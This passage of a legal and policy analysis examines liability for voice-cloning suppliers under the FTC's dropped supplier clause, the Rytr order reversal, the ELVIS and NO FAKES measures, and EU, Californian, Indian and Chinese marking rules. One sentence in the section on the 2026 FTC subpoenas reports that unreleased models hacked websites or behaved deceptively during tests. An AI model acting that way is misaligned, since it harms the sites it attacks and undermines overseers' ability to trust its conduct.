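Opponents also complained that the FTC was regulating misuse that might never happen. The Consumer Technology Association and TechNet, another industry group, warned that firms would stop developing useful products because a fraudster might misuse them. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, argued that the doctrine requires a supplier to pass on a false representation, and that the FTC had not identified any supplier that did. But the FTC's 2025 list does not require this, since a supplier's knowledge of what a customer will do can be enough.

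Small developers faced the greatest risk. Szóka and Jung argued that only the largest companies could bear liability for being an unintentional conduit for fraud. At an FTC meeting that May, Szóka added that essentially every AI developer has reason to know that criminals can use generative AI for impersonation, according to TechFreedom. The clause covered what customers will do rather than what they can do, but the difference is slight for a popular tool.

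The FTC weakened its position by claiming that the supplement would impose no compliance costs because Section 5 already prohibited the same conduct. Andreessen Horowitz rightly disputed this. Khan wanted liability to fall on the companies "best positioned to halt" misuse, and halting misuse costs money. Brookman and Gedye more candidly accepted that some firms would have to pay for safeguards, and called this a reasonable cost of doing business. They also noted that few companies offered voice cloning to the public, and that Microsoft and OpenAI had built cloning tools but held them back, though neither point reduces the burden on a start-up whose only product is voice cloning.

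Supporters' better reply drew on the FTC's own record on data security. Since 2005 the agency has held companies responsible for failing to protect customers' data from hackers, even though the hackers commit the theft. Brookman and Gedye argued that a firm should likewise take reasonable steps to stop fraudsters from using its product. The comparison is useful, but a shop that loses card numbers has harmed its own customers, whereas a cloning service has usually never dealt with the victim. Still, the victim can do little to avoid the call, and the service may be able to prevent it.

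Consumer Federation of America (2024) and other consumer groups wanted liability to discourage firms from equipping fraudsters. Much of the dispute concerned how much a supplier would have to know. SIIA wanted the FTC to prove actual knowledge. Szóka and Jung suggested borrowing a test from the FTC's telemarketing rule, which also covers a supplier that "consciously avoids knowing" what its customer is doing. The choice would make little difference to a service that reads complaints and ignores them, but it matters for one that is less well informed:

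| Test | Reads complaints about a customer and ignores them | Deletes complaints unread to avoid learning more | Carelessly misses an obvious pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Knowledge or conscious avoidance | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Knowledge or reason to know | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Brookman and Gedye objected that a test of actual knowledge would reward companies for putting "their heads in the sand". The telemarketing test would meet that objection without making suppliers liable for carelessness, but under it the FTC would have to prove why a company failed to investigate.

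Szóka and Jung also raised Section 230, the US law that protects internet services from liability for content that others create. They thought it might protect a chatbot that rearranges other people's text, but conceded that deepfakes may sometimes fall outside it. It seems doubtful that the law protects a cloning service, since its software generates speech that the copied person never said.

### How the supplier clause disappeared

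Before the FTC can issue a rule of this kind, it must offer an informal hearing and resolve any important factual disputes, with cross-examination if necessary. Six organisations asked for a hearing, and each wanted the FTC to settle factual questions about the supplier clause, such as how much it would cost and whether it would discourage new products.

On 26 December the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not proceed with the supplier liability clause "at this time". It gave no reason. The decision removed every disputed fact from the hearing, leaving only the ban on impersonating individuals to consider. With a new administration weeks away, the commissioners may have wanted to preserve the less controversial half of the proposal. The FTC reported that the vote was 5–0, so the change of administration did not end the clause.

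The hearing took place on 17 January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* by Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that spoke at it. The FTC does not appear to have finalised the ban on impersonating individuals since then. The rule in force still covers someone who poses as a sheriff, but not someone who poses as the victim's grandson.

If the FTC was right that Section 5 already prohibited the conduct described in the clause, that conduct remained illegal even without the clause. The FTC could still sue a supplier under Section 5, and had recently tried this against a company called Rytr. But dropping the clause deprived the agency of a faster way to obtain refunds and penalties, and suppliers of a clear warning.

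### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, and one of its many functions generated customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that a subscriber could enter very little and receive a detailed review containing specifics the subscriber had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of providing the means and instrumentalities of deception, and of an unfair practice, because the function's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews.

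Rytr settled. The final order, of 16 December 2024, barred it for 20 years from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, and Ferguson became chairman the following month.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, with the company's consent. Only two commissioners remained, Ferguson and Mark Meador. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* notes that in the past 25 years the agency had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify the order rather than cancel it.

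The FTC gave mainly legal reasons. It said that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material itself, and that its tool was not inherently deceptive because a customer could use it to draft an honest review. The original complaint also had not alleged that anyone had published one of the tool's reviews, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that subscribers were using them to deceive anyone.

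The unfairness claim failed for a similar reason. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC found that the complaint neither showed a likely injury nor properly accounted for the tool's benefits. Because it found no violation, the FTC concluded that the order burdened innovation without protecting anyone.

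The criticism of the complaint is fair because the agency had not shown what happened to the reviews, although someone who generates thousands of them is probably not writing about their own purchases. The decision does not show that a stronger case against an AI supplier would fail.

### What the reasoning means for cloning services

In his dissent, which the FTC quoted when it cancelled the order, Ferguson argued that the case against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones. This is the argument for regulating the use of a tool rather than the tool itself, on the grounds that the fraudster chooses to deceive, fraud is already a crime, and restricting the tool also burdens honest users.

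The comparison with a pencil maker fits some suppliers better than others. The publisher of an open-weight model is in much the same position as a pencil maker, who cannot see what customers write or take the pencil back. A hosted cloning service, however, typically receives the voice sample and the script, generates the recording on its own computers, and can close the account at any time. Khan argued for liability on the principle that responsibility should match "capability and control", which would make a hosted service more responsible than the publisher of an open-weight model.

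The FTC's reasoning in 2025 leaves room for only a narrow case against such a service. The agency would have to identify a customer who used a clone to deceive someone and show that the service had reason to know what the customer would do. The injury would be easier to prove than in Rytr's case, because victims of impersonation lose measurable sums. Tracing the clone to a service would be difficult because most families have no recording of the call, unlike the investigators who linked the fake Biden recording to ElevenLabs.

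An unfairness claim might avoid the need to prove what the service knew about a particular customer. The FTC could argue that the unfair practice is cloning voices without checking for consent, not voice cloning itself. It would then weigh the harm against the benefits of skipping the check, which are mostly convenience and lower costs. The data security cases give this approach some support. But the current Commission has stressed the benefits of new tools, and would probably demand evidence that a missing check had led to actual losses.

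Inside Privacy expects Ferguson's FTC to concentrate on AI companies that deceive their own customers, for example about what their products can do. If a cloning service falsely advertised that it verified consent, the agency could pursue that claim without relying on means and instrumentalities liability. This gives suppliers an incentive not to promise safeguards.

Reed Smith, another law firm, expects the FTC to apply means and instrumentalities more sparingly. But a future Commission could read the same cases more broadly, since the set-aside is not a court ruling. Congress could also write a similar test into law by passing the pending AI Scam Prevention Act.

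### The petition and the 2026 subpoenas

In August 2025, four months before the Rytr reversal, Consumer Reports delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures to the FTC. It asked the agency to investigate voice-cloning companies under Section 5 and to restart work on the individual impersonation rule, according to its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*. The organisation had recently tested six cloning products and found that most lacked meaningful safeguards. It also asked state attorneys general to use their own consumer protection laws, which they can enforce whatever the FTC's priorities.

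The FTC has not announced a new rulemaking or a case against a voice-cloning service in response. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) publicised a complaint to the FTC and state attorneys general accusing the voice-cloning platform Speechify of unfair and deceptive practices. The complaint relies partly on the same section of the Act.

The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but apparently not over impersonation fraud. A spokesperson confirmed that the FTC was investigating possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported in *Scoop* that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models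 hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests.

Neither account mentions impersonation fraud or voice cloning. Curi's article uses the word "fraudulent", but to describe Anthropic's use of government computer systems. The demands are not public, and a broad request about safeguards could cover documents on how the companies prevent scams. But the reported focus is on the developers' own conduct and what they told consumers, not on whether they should pay for frauds their customers commit.

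## Laws that give people rights over their voice and likeness

People whose voices are used in a fraud can also sue, without waiting for the FTC to act. Most American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people sue anyone who uses their identity commercially without permission. It is best known from celebrities' lawsuits over false endorsements. Since 2024, legislators have tried to extend the right to cover digital replicas (the statutory term for realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or likeness) and the tools that make them.

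A voice-cloning company can break such a law by selling a clone of an actor's voice, or by providing a tool that someone else uses to copy a voice. In fraud cases, a claim against the company would usually have to be based on the tool, because the customer chooses whose voice to copy.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, known as the ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It added voice to the features protected by a 1984 law. "Voice" includes a simulation if listeners can readily identify the person. Every individual has this right, whether or not they are famous.

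Three clauses create liability. The first covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's voice or likeness without consent to advertise, raise funds or solicit donations or purchases. A fake celebrity advertisement for an investment club fits this clause well. A caller who imitates a grandson's voice to ask for bail money is arguably raising funds, but a court might decide that the term refers to charity appeals.

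The second clause prohibits making someone's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person did not authorise it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *The ELVIS Act* that no commercial motive is necessary. But a fraudulent call to one person may not make the voice available "to the public". The clause also covers anyone who "transmits" a voice, and it is debatable whether the transmission must be public too.

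The third clause applies to anyone who distributes an algorithm, software or service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness", if they know that making the voice or likeness available was not authorised. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* calls this a novel form of secondary liability, because it applies to people who never used the voice themselves.

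The Act does not define "primary", nor does it require the tool's main purpose to be making unauthorised copies. An app that reproduces a singer's voice with the singer's permission meets the description, and only the knowledge requirement protects its maker. That requirement is also awkward, because it concerns the use of the voice, while the supplier's own act is distributing the tool. A supplier could argue that it did not know what its customers would publish.

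Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, courts can order an offender to stop and award damages, according to Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*. A violation is also a misdemeanour, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail, the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The Act exempts news, commentary, satire and fleeting uses to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

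The Act is stricter with media that carry unlawful advertisements. They used to be liable only if they knew that the use was unauthorised, but they are now also liable if they "reasonably should have known". This lower standard, which resembles the FTC's abandoned "reason to know" test, does not apply to toolmakers.

### The two federal bills

The *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in January 2024, would have made it unlawful to offer a "personalized cloning service" to the public without the consent of the people it copied. The bill defined such a service as any software, tool or device whose primary purpose or function was to produce replicas of "particular, identified individuals". Suppliers would have owed at least $50,000 per violation, even if they did not know that consent was missing. Anyone who knowingly facilitated an unauthorised copy could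 also have been liable.

Critics thought the bill's definition of a cloning service was much too broad. Valases, writing for a George Washington University project on deepfakes, argued that it could cover an ordinary phone or computer, making the manufacturer liable for $50,000 on every sale. That seems unlikely, because producing replicas of identified people is not a phone's primary function. The objection is stronger for a camera app, since the bill defined a "digital depiction" to include any digitally created replica of a person's likeness. The bill never left committee and lapsed in January 2025.

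The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines the forbidden tool more tightly. A product is covered if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its makers designed it primarily to copy specifically identified people without authorisation
- it has only limited commercial use apart from such copying
- its supplier markets it for such copying, or knowingly works with someone who does.

The wording closely follows the part of US copyright law that bans tools for breaking digital locks. To be liable, a supplier must also know that its product fits the description or wilfully avoid finding out; carelessness is not enough.

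The bill gives a safe harbour to suppliers of products that meet none of the three conditions. They are not liable under the bill for replicas that customers publish, even if they know about them. A cloning service that ignored four complaints about one customer would very probably have broken the FTC's proposed rule, but the NO FAKES Act would protect it. The bill also states that online services have no general duty to monitor for replicas.

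| | ELVIS Act | No AI FRAUD Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool covered | Primary purpose or function is producing a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness | Primary purpose or function is producing replicas of particular, identified people | Designed or marketed to copy specifically identified people without permission, or of little other commercial use |
| What the supplier must know | That the use of the voice or likeness is unauthorised | Nothing | That the product fits the definition (wilful avoidance also counts) |
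| Minimum damages from a company | No fixed sum | $50,000 per violation | Usually $25,000 per product |
| Status | In force since July 2024 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Blocked on the Senate floor in September 2026 |

The NO FAKES bill would set damages per product rather than per clone, so a company whose app had produced a million unauthorised clips might owe a particular singer only $25,000. The singer could instead claim actual losses plus the company's profits if these came to more, and could also claim punitive damages if the company acted wilfully. An online platform that carried the app and made no good-faith effort to follow the bill's takedown rules could owe $750,000.

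The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September its Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, citing free speech and asking whether the bill might cover satire, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. The bill exempts satire and parody, but only when the use is "consistent with the public interest", a phrase whose meaning is open to dispute. Like the fraud bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

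### Which tools the laws would catch

The ELVIS Act is more naturally read as covering tools built around a particular person, such as an Elvis Presley voice generator, than general services that clone any voice a customer uploads. One could argue that it covers general services too, because every clone they make is of a particular person, which makes producing particular people's voices their primary function. Even on that reading, a service would be liable only if it knew that the use of a voice was unauthorised.

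The same service would almost certainly avoid liability under the NO FAKES Act, because it would have many lawful customers, such as authors who narrate their own books, and its makers would not have designed it to copy a "specifically identified" person. The service would have faced a greater risk of liability under the No AI FRAUD Act, because a court that adopted the broader reading would not have had to consider what its makers knew.

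An app that offers the voices of 50 named celebrities and advertises prank calls is a much easier case. Its whole purpose is to copy particular people, and its makers know whether they have licences. All three measures would probably cover it. Both federal bills rule out disclaimers as a defence, so a notice that the voices are unofficial would not help. Arguing that customers produce parody would be a weak excuse, because the app would also be useful for fake endorsements.

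An open-weight model that can imitate any voice from a short sample is at least as safe from these laws as the general service, because its primary function is general and the publisher usually doesn't know who is using it. But if a hobbyist adapts the model to one singer's recordings and publishes the result, that version exists to produce a particular person's voice. The hobbyist could then be liable under the ELVIS Act, and would owe at least $5,000 under the NO FAKES Act.

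Fraudsters can therefore avoid the tools that these laws restrict. No app is sold specifically for imitating a private person such as Jennifer DeStefano's daughter, so a criminal who wants to copy her voice needs a tool that works on anyone. The laws are more useful against celebrity investment scams, where a ready-made voice might save the scammer some work, but a general tool can copy a celebrity just as well.

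A test that covered every tool capable of cloning a voice would face the same objection about general-purpose tools that the FTC's proposal faced. Legislators could instead require general-purpose services to check for consent, but none of these three measures does.

### The voice actors against Lovo and ElevenLabs

The most informative American case so far is a lawsuit that two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, filed in May 2024 against Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated voice-overs. The case did not involve the ELVIS Act. The actors alleged that Lovo had hired them through the freelancing website Fiverr without revealing who it was. Sage received $400 in 2019 for what the client called test scripts for radio advertisements, and Lehrman received $1,200 in 2020 for recordings for "research purposes only". Both asked how the client would use the recordings, and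 the client assured them that the use would be internal or limited to research.

They later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and one of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers complained, Lovo confirmed it had made both from the Fiverr recordings but said it had permission. The actors also sought to represent other people whose voices Lovo had used.

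Judge Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, let part of the case continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, went through the claims in detail:

| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York right of publicity | Survived | A clone can count as a person's voice, and Lovo used the clones commercially |
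| Breach of contract | Survived | The messages on Fiverr limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived in part | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright in Sage's recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly played the recording itself to investors |
| Copyright, for training the model | Failed, but open to amendment | The complaint did not explain how training worked |
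| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Failed | Copyright protects a recording, not the sound of a voice |
| Federal trademark law | Failed | The voices were the product for sale, not a brand |
| Fraud | Failed | It repeated the contract claim and did not properly state the loss |

New York's publicity law long predates voice cloning. In 2021 the state added a section on digital replicas of dead performers, and Lovo argued that living people must therefore have no such protection. Judge Oetken disagreed, because courts had already applied the older law to digital replicas of living people and nothing suggested that legislators wanted to change that. He also found that the law could apply even though Lovo sold the voices under invented names.

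The ruling helps people who are not famous, since neither actor was widely known. But New York's law covers only advertising and trade, and Tushnet doubts that it covers selling a cloned voice as a product without advertising. The facts were also unusually bad for Lovo, which had obtained the recordings itself and put the clones in its catalogue. The decision does not settle whether a service is liable when a customer uploads a stranger's voice.

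No trial will settle that question soon. The actors amended their complaint, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss it. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the company filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, less than three weeks before the hearing. The filing automatically halted the suit. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, which would cover little of the damages if many actors won. The right to sue does little to make a small supplier careful if the supplier can close down before judgment.

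ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden recording, faced a similar suit. In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett accused it of using their recordings to create two of its stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam". This suit, too, was about voices the company offered its customers, not voices that customers uploaded. It ended in a settlement, so it set no precedent.

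### Who wanted these laws, and who can sue

Performers and record companies did most of the campaigning for these laws. The law firm Benesch finds it unsurprising that Tennessee acted first, given the size of its music industry. The ELVIS Act lets a record company with an exclusive contract sue over a copy of its artist's voice, and both federal bills contain similar provisions. The Recording Academy runs the Grammy Awards, and its *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* describes the committee vote as the result of two years of advocacy by the academy and its members.

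The findings in the No AI FRAUD Act cite two songs with cloned voices, a dental advertisement with a fake Tom Hanks, and sexual images of women and girls. Despite the bill's title, they do not mention scams that impersonate relatives in distress or executives. Sponsors of the NO FAKES Act do talk about scams. María Elvira Salazar, who leads the House version, names scammers among those who should not own a person's identity, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Updated NO FAKES Act proposed by Salazar, Blackburn*. But the bill's provisions are much better suited to an artist trying to remove a fake song than to a family trying to recover money.

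A coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms supports the NO FAKES Act (S&P Global, 2026). The Act's safe harbour for general tools probably makes it easier for the technology firms to support it.

The right belongs to the person whose voice the fraudster copied, not the person who lost money. If a clone fooled Sharon Brightwell, the claim would belong to her daughter. The NO FAKES Act would let a parent sue on behalf of a child under 18, which would have helped DeStefano, whose daughter was 15. But DeStefano would have been enforcing her daughter's right to her own voice, not seeking compensation for the terror DeStefano herself felt.

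Even the daughters might have no claim under the NO FAKES Act, because it covers replicas displayed or transmitted to the public, and a private call probably does not qualify. If a court decided otherwise, Brightwell's daughter could claim the fraudster's profits, so Brightwell's money might in theory go to her daughter instead of to her. Either way, the bill would not allow a claim against the maker of a general cloning tool.

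Celebrities who appear in fake investment advertisements have a much better case, because the advertisements are public and the celebrities' names are valuable. The NO FAKES Act would let them demand an advertisement's removal and obtain a subpoena to identify whoever posted it. Removal could protect people who have not yet seen the advertisement, but those who have already paid would still need to bring a different claim, such as fraud.

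### Denmark, China and India

In June 2025 the Danish government proposed amending copyright law so that people could object to realistic imitations of their face, body or voice. The right would belong to everyone, not only performers, and parody and satire would remain lawful. The government planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. The proposal would prohibit sharing an imitation with the public without consent, so it targets the people who post deepfakes and the platforms that carry them. It would not cover making a cloning tool or using a cloned voice in a private call to a relative.

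Courts in Asia have gone further against suppliers. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice much as it protects their portrait. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied it in a case brought by a voice artist. A media company had given her audiobook recordings to a software company, which turned them into a text-to-speech product. The court ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) and held that owning the recordings did not give the media company permission to let others clone her voice. As in the Lovo case, the suppliers had chosen the voice themselves.

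In July 2024 the Bombay High Court issued an interim order for the Indian singer Arijit Singh against websites offering tools that convert speech into his voice. The judge held that providing such a tool without a celebrity's permission violates the celebrity's rights. This reasoning concerns tools that offer a celebrity's voice, and it does not obviously extend to a service that will copy anyone's.

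### Whether Washington could override the state laws

Some politicians and technology companies want Congress to pre-empt (block or replace) state AI laws. In 2025 Cruz backed a ban on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. Blackburn, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act, negotiated a five-year version with an exception for laws on voice and likeness. The exception would not have protected laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a supplier could still have challenged the act's tool clause. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

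In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the ELVIS Act remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. The White House has since sent Congress a framework for national AI legislation. The framework supports the NO FAKES Act, according to *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), a statement from the RIAA, the record industry's trade association. It also proposes barring states from penalising developers for what third parties do with their models. Tennessee could argue that its tool clause punishes suppliers for their own decision to distribute a tool for copying a particular person. A state law that made general cloning services liable for their customers' frauds would be much harder to defend.

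In summer 2026, negotiators tried and failed to combine pre-emption, child safety and the NO FAKES Act in one package. Blackburn has also included the NO FAKES Act in her own wider AI bill, according to the bill's contents list (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

The NO FAKES Act would override some state law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said in its summary of an earlier version, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, that the bill would pre-empt "future state laws regulating digital replicas". The narrower 2026 text would override state claims over replicas in an "expressive work", such as a song or film, and would exempt laws that existed on 2 January 2025. The ELVIS Act and New York's publicity law would remain in force. States could probably still pass new laws against cloning for fraud, because a fraudulent phone call is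 unlikely to count as an expressive work.

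## Rules that make suppliers mark synthetic audio and video

Most laws on voice and likeness pose little legal risk to a general cloning service, but marking rules apply to it directly. The European Union, China, India and California now require suppliers to add signals to synthetic audio and video so that software, and sometimes listeners, can recognise it as AI-made. The tools can still copy any voice, and a mark can protect a victim only if somebody checks for it.

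### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 contains its transparency duties, and three of them matter for impersonation fraud:

- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made.
- Deployers who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
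- Providers of systems that converse with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI.

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A cloning service is therefore normally a provider, even if another company trained the model. A deployer is anyone who uses the system, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional.

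The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that providers must mark. Providers must also give people a way to check for the mark and get a readable result. Marking and detection must be effective and reliable, work with other companies' systems, and withstand both ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks. These requirements apply only as far as current technology allows. The cost of a technique also counts, but a provider's own lack of resources does not exempt it.

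Providers need not mark routine edits such as noise reduction, or the customised voices that some people with disabilities use to communicate. Unrecorded live output may also be exempt, but only if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed to the output know that it is AI-made. The victim of a fraudulent call does not know that the voice is AI-made, so the maker of a voice-conversion tool could not easily rely on this exemption.

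The duty applies to systems but not to the models inside them, so a developer who publishes only an open-source speech model does not have to mark anything, although the Commission encourages developers to build marking into their models. If the developer publishes a ready-to-use application, the duty applies even if the application is free and open-source.

The Act covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, but the Commission does not think incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use is enough. An American service that does not sell in Europe would probably not break the Act just because a fraudster used it to call someone in Lyon.

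The deployer's duty to disclose deepfakes is almost useless against fraud. It presumably applies to career fraudsters, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, but only honest deployers, such as advertisers and broadcasters, will comply.

The third duty could matter more as fraudsters automate their calls. An AI agent that telephones people must identify itself aloud at the start of the call, and again if asked. A hidden watermark does not satisfy this duty. A fraudster who rented a compliant agent would have to stop it from announcing itself. But the duty probably does not cover a fraudster who speaks through voice-conversion software, because the victim is then talking to a person.

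Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to start marking. That grace period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

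The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a voice-cloning start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000. National regulators and the Commission's AI Office enforce the duties, and anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken them can complain. No fine under Article 50 appears to be public yet, but the deadline passed only recently.

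### The code of practice

Article 50 does not tell providers which marking technique to use. The details are in a voluntary code, which the Commission announced on 10 June 2026 in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. A month later, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

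Signatories must use more than one kind of mark because no single technique is currently good enough, according to *Transparency of AI-generated content* by the law firm Slaughter and May. The two main layers are digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a notice from the picture agency association CEPIC, mentions an optional third layer, in which the provider keeps a fingerprint or log of each output to compare with suspicious files later.

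Signatories also promise, where feasible, not to remove metadata marks from content their systems transform. Their terms of service must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Fraudsters will ignore the terms, but breaking them gives the service a reason to close the account.

About 190 organisations have signed the EU's transparency code for AI-generated content, according to *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, a report by the civil society project CADE. The European Commission names Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the video company Synthesia among those that signed the section for providers. Google has also been working with other companies on its own watermark, SynthID. Google's partners include OpenAI and ElevenLabs, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code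 of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

Signing the code makes supervision simpler, because regulators will mainly check whether the company follows it, but it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. A company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

### California, India and China

The other three sets of rules differ in whom they bind and in what the mark must contain:

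| Rules | Who must mark | What cloned speech must carry | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers of generative systems | A machine-readable mark | August 2026; older systems December 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers with more than a million monthly users | A hidden disclosure of the provider, system, time and a unique identifier | August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
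| India, 2026 amendment to the IT rules | Online services that offer synthesis tools | A spoken notice at the start, and permanent metadata where feasible | February 2026 | Loss of immunity for users' content |
| China, rules of 2023 and 2025 | Synthesis services | An audible label and metadata | January 2023 and September 2025 | Set by other laws |

California enacted its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. Large providers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also offer users a visible or audible label, but users can decline it, so fraudsters are unlikely to use it.

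A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. The threshold of a million users leaves out small cloning services, so a fraudster could still use one to make unmarked audio. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for penalties, but no case is public so far. The federal government's campaign against state AI laws could also affect this Act.

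From January 2027, California will also require large social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines to look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute and show users what they find. It will bar websites that host generative systems for download from knowingly offering one that leaves out the required disclosure. Neither duty covers ordinary telephone calls.

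India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover synthetic audio and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. A service that offers tools for making such content must label it and must not let users remove the label. An earlier draft would have required the label to fill the first tenth of an audio clip, but the final version requires only a prominent label at the beginning.

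Unlike Article 50, the Indian rules also require the service to take reasonable technical measures to prevent unlawful output, including content that deceptively misrepresents someone's identity or voice. If a cloning service let any customer clone a stranger's voice, a regulator could ask what measures it had taken. Large social media companies must make users declare whether an upload is synthetic and must use technical means to check the answer. The main sanction is losing immunity for what users post, which is a serious threat to a social network but matters less to a cloning service, since it may be responsible anyway for speech that its software generates.

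**China** regulated earlier and more broadly. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since 10 January 2023, require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and to stop unverified users from publishing content. When a tool edits a face or voice, the service must prompt the user to tell the person being imitated or altered and get their separate consent.

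The consent rule addresses the main problem in voice-cloning fraud, which is that the person copied has not agreed. But the text requires the service to prompt the user and does not expressly require it to check the answer, so a fraudster can tick a box. The identity check may deter fraud better because it links a cloned voice to a named account, unless the fraudster has borrowed or bought someone else's identity.

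Further measures, in force since 1 September 2025, specify the marks. Synthetic audio must carry an audible label, either a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The file's metadata must identify the service and include a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. If a user asks for a file with no audible label, the service can provide it but must explain the user's own duty to label it and must keep a record for at least six months. Social media platforms must check the metadata of uploads and warn viewers about synthetic content.

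These rules set no fines of their own and rely on penalties in other laws. In June 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign's targets included products that cloned voices or faces without consent, but the total also covers many other violations.

### Fraud was one motive among several

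The oldest of these rules predate the best-known voice-cloning cases. The European Commission proposed requiring disclosure of deepfakes in April 2021, nearly two years before the voice-cloning scam call to Jennifer DeStefano. China issued its deep synthesis rules in November 2022. They require services to have systems against telecom fraud, but are also part of the state's wider control of online information.

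California's legislators mainly wanted the public to be able to tell authentic content from AI content. India's government named financial fraud, misinformation, damaged reputations and manipulated elections as risks when it published its draft in 2025. The final EU law also lists impersonation and fraud among the risks that transparency should reduce. The Arup theft and the fake Biden calls may have added urgency, but they did not start this kind of regulation.

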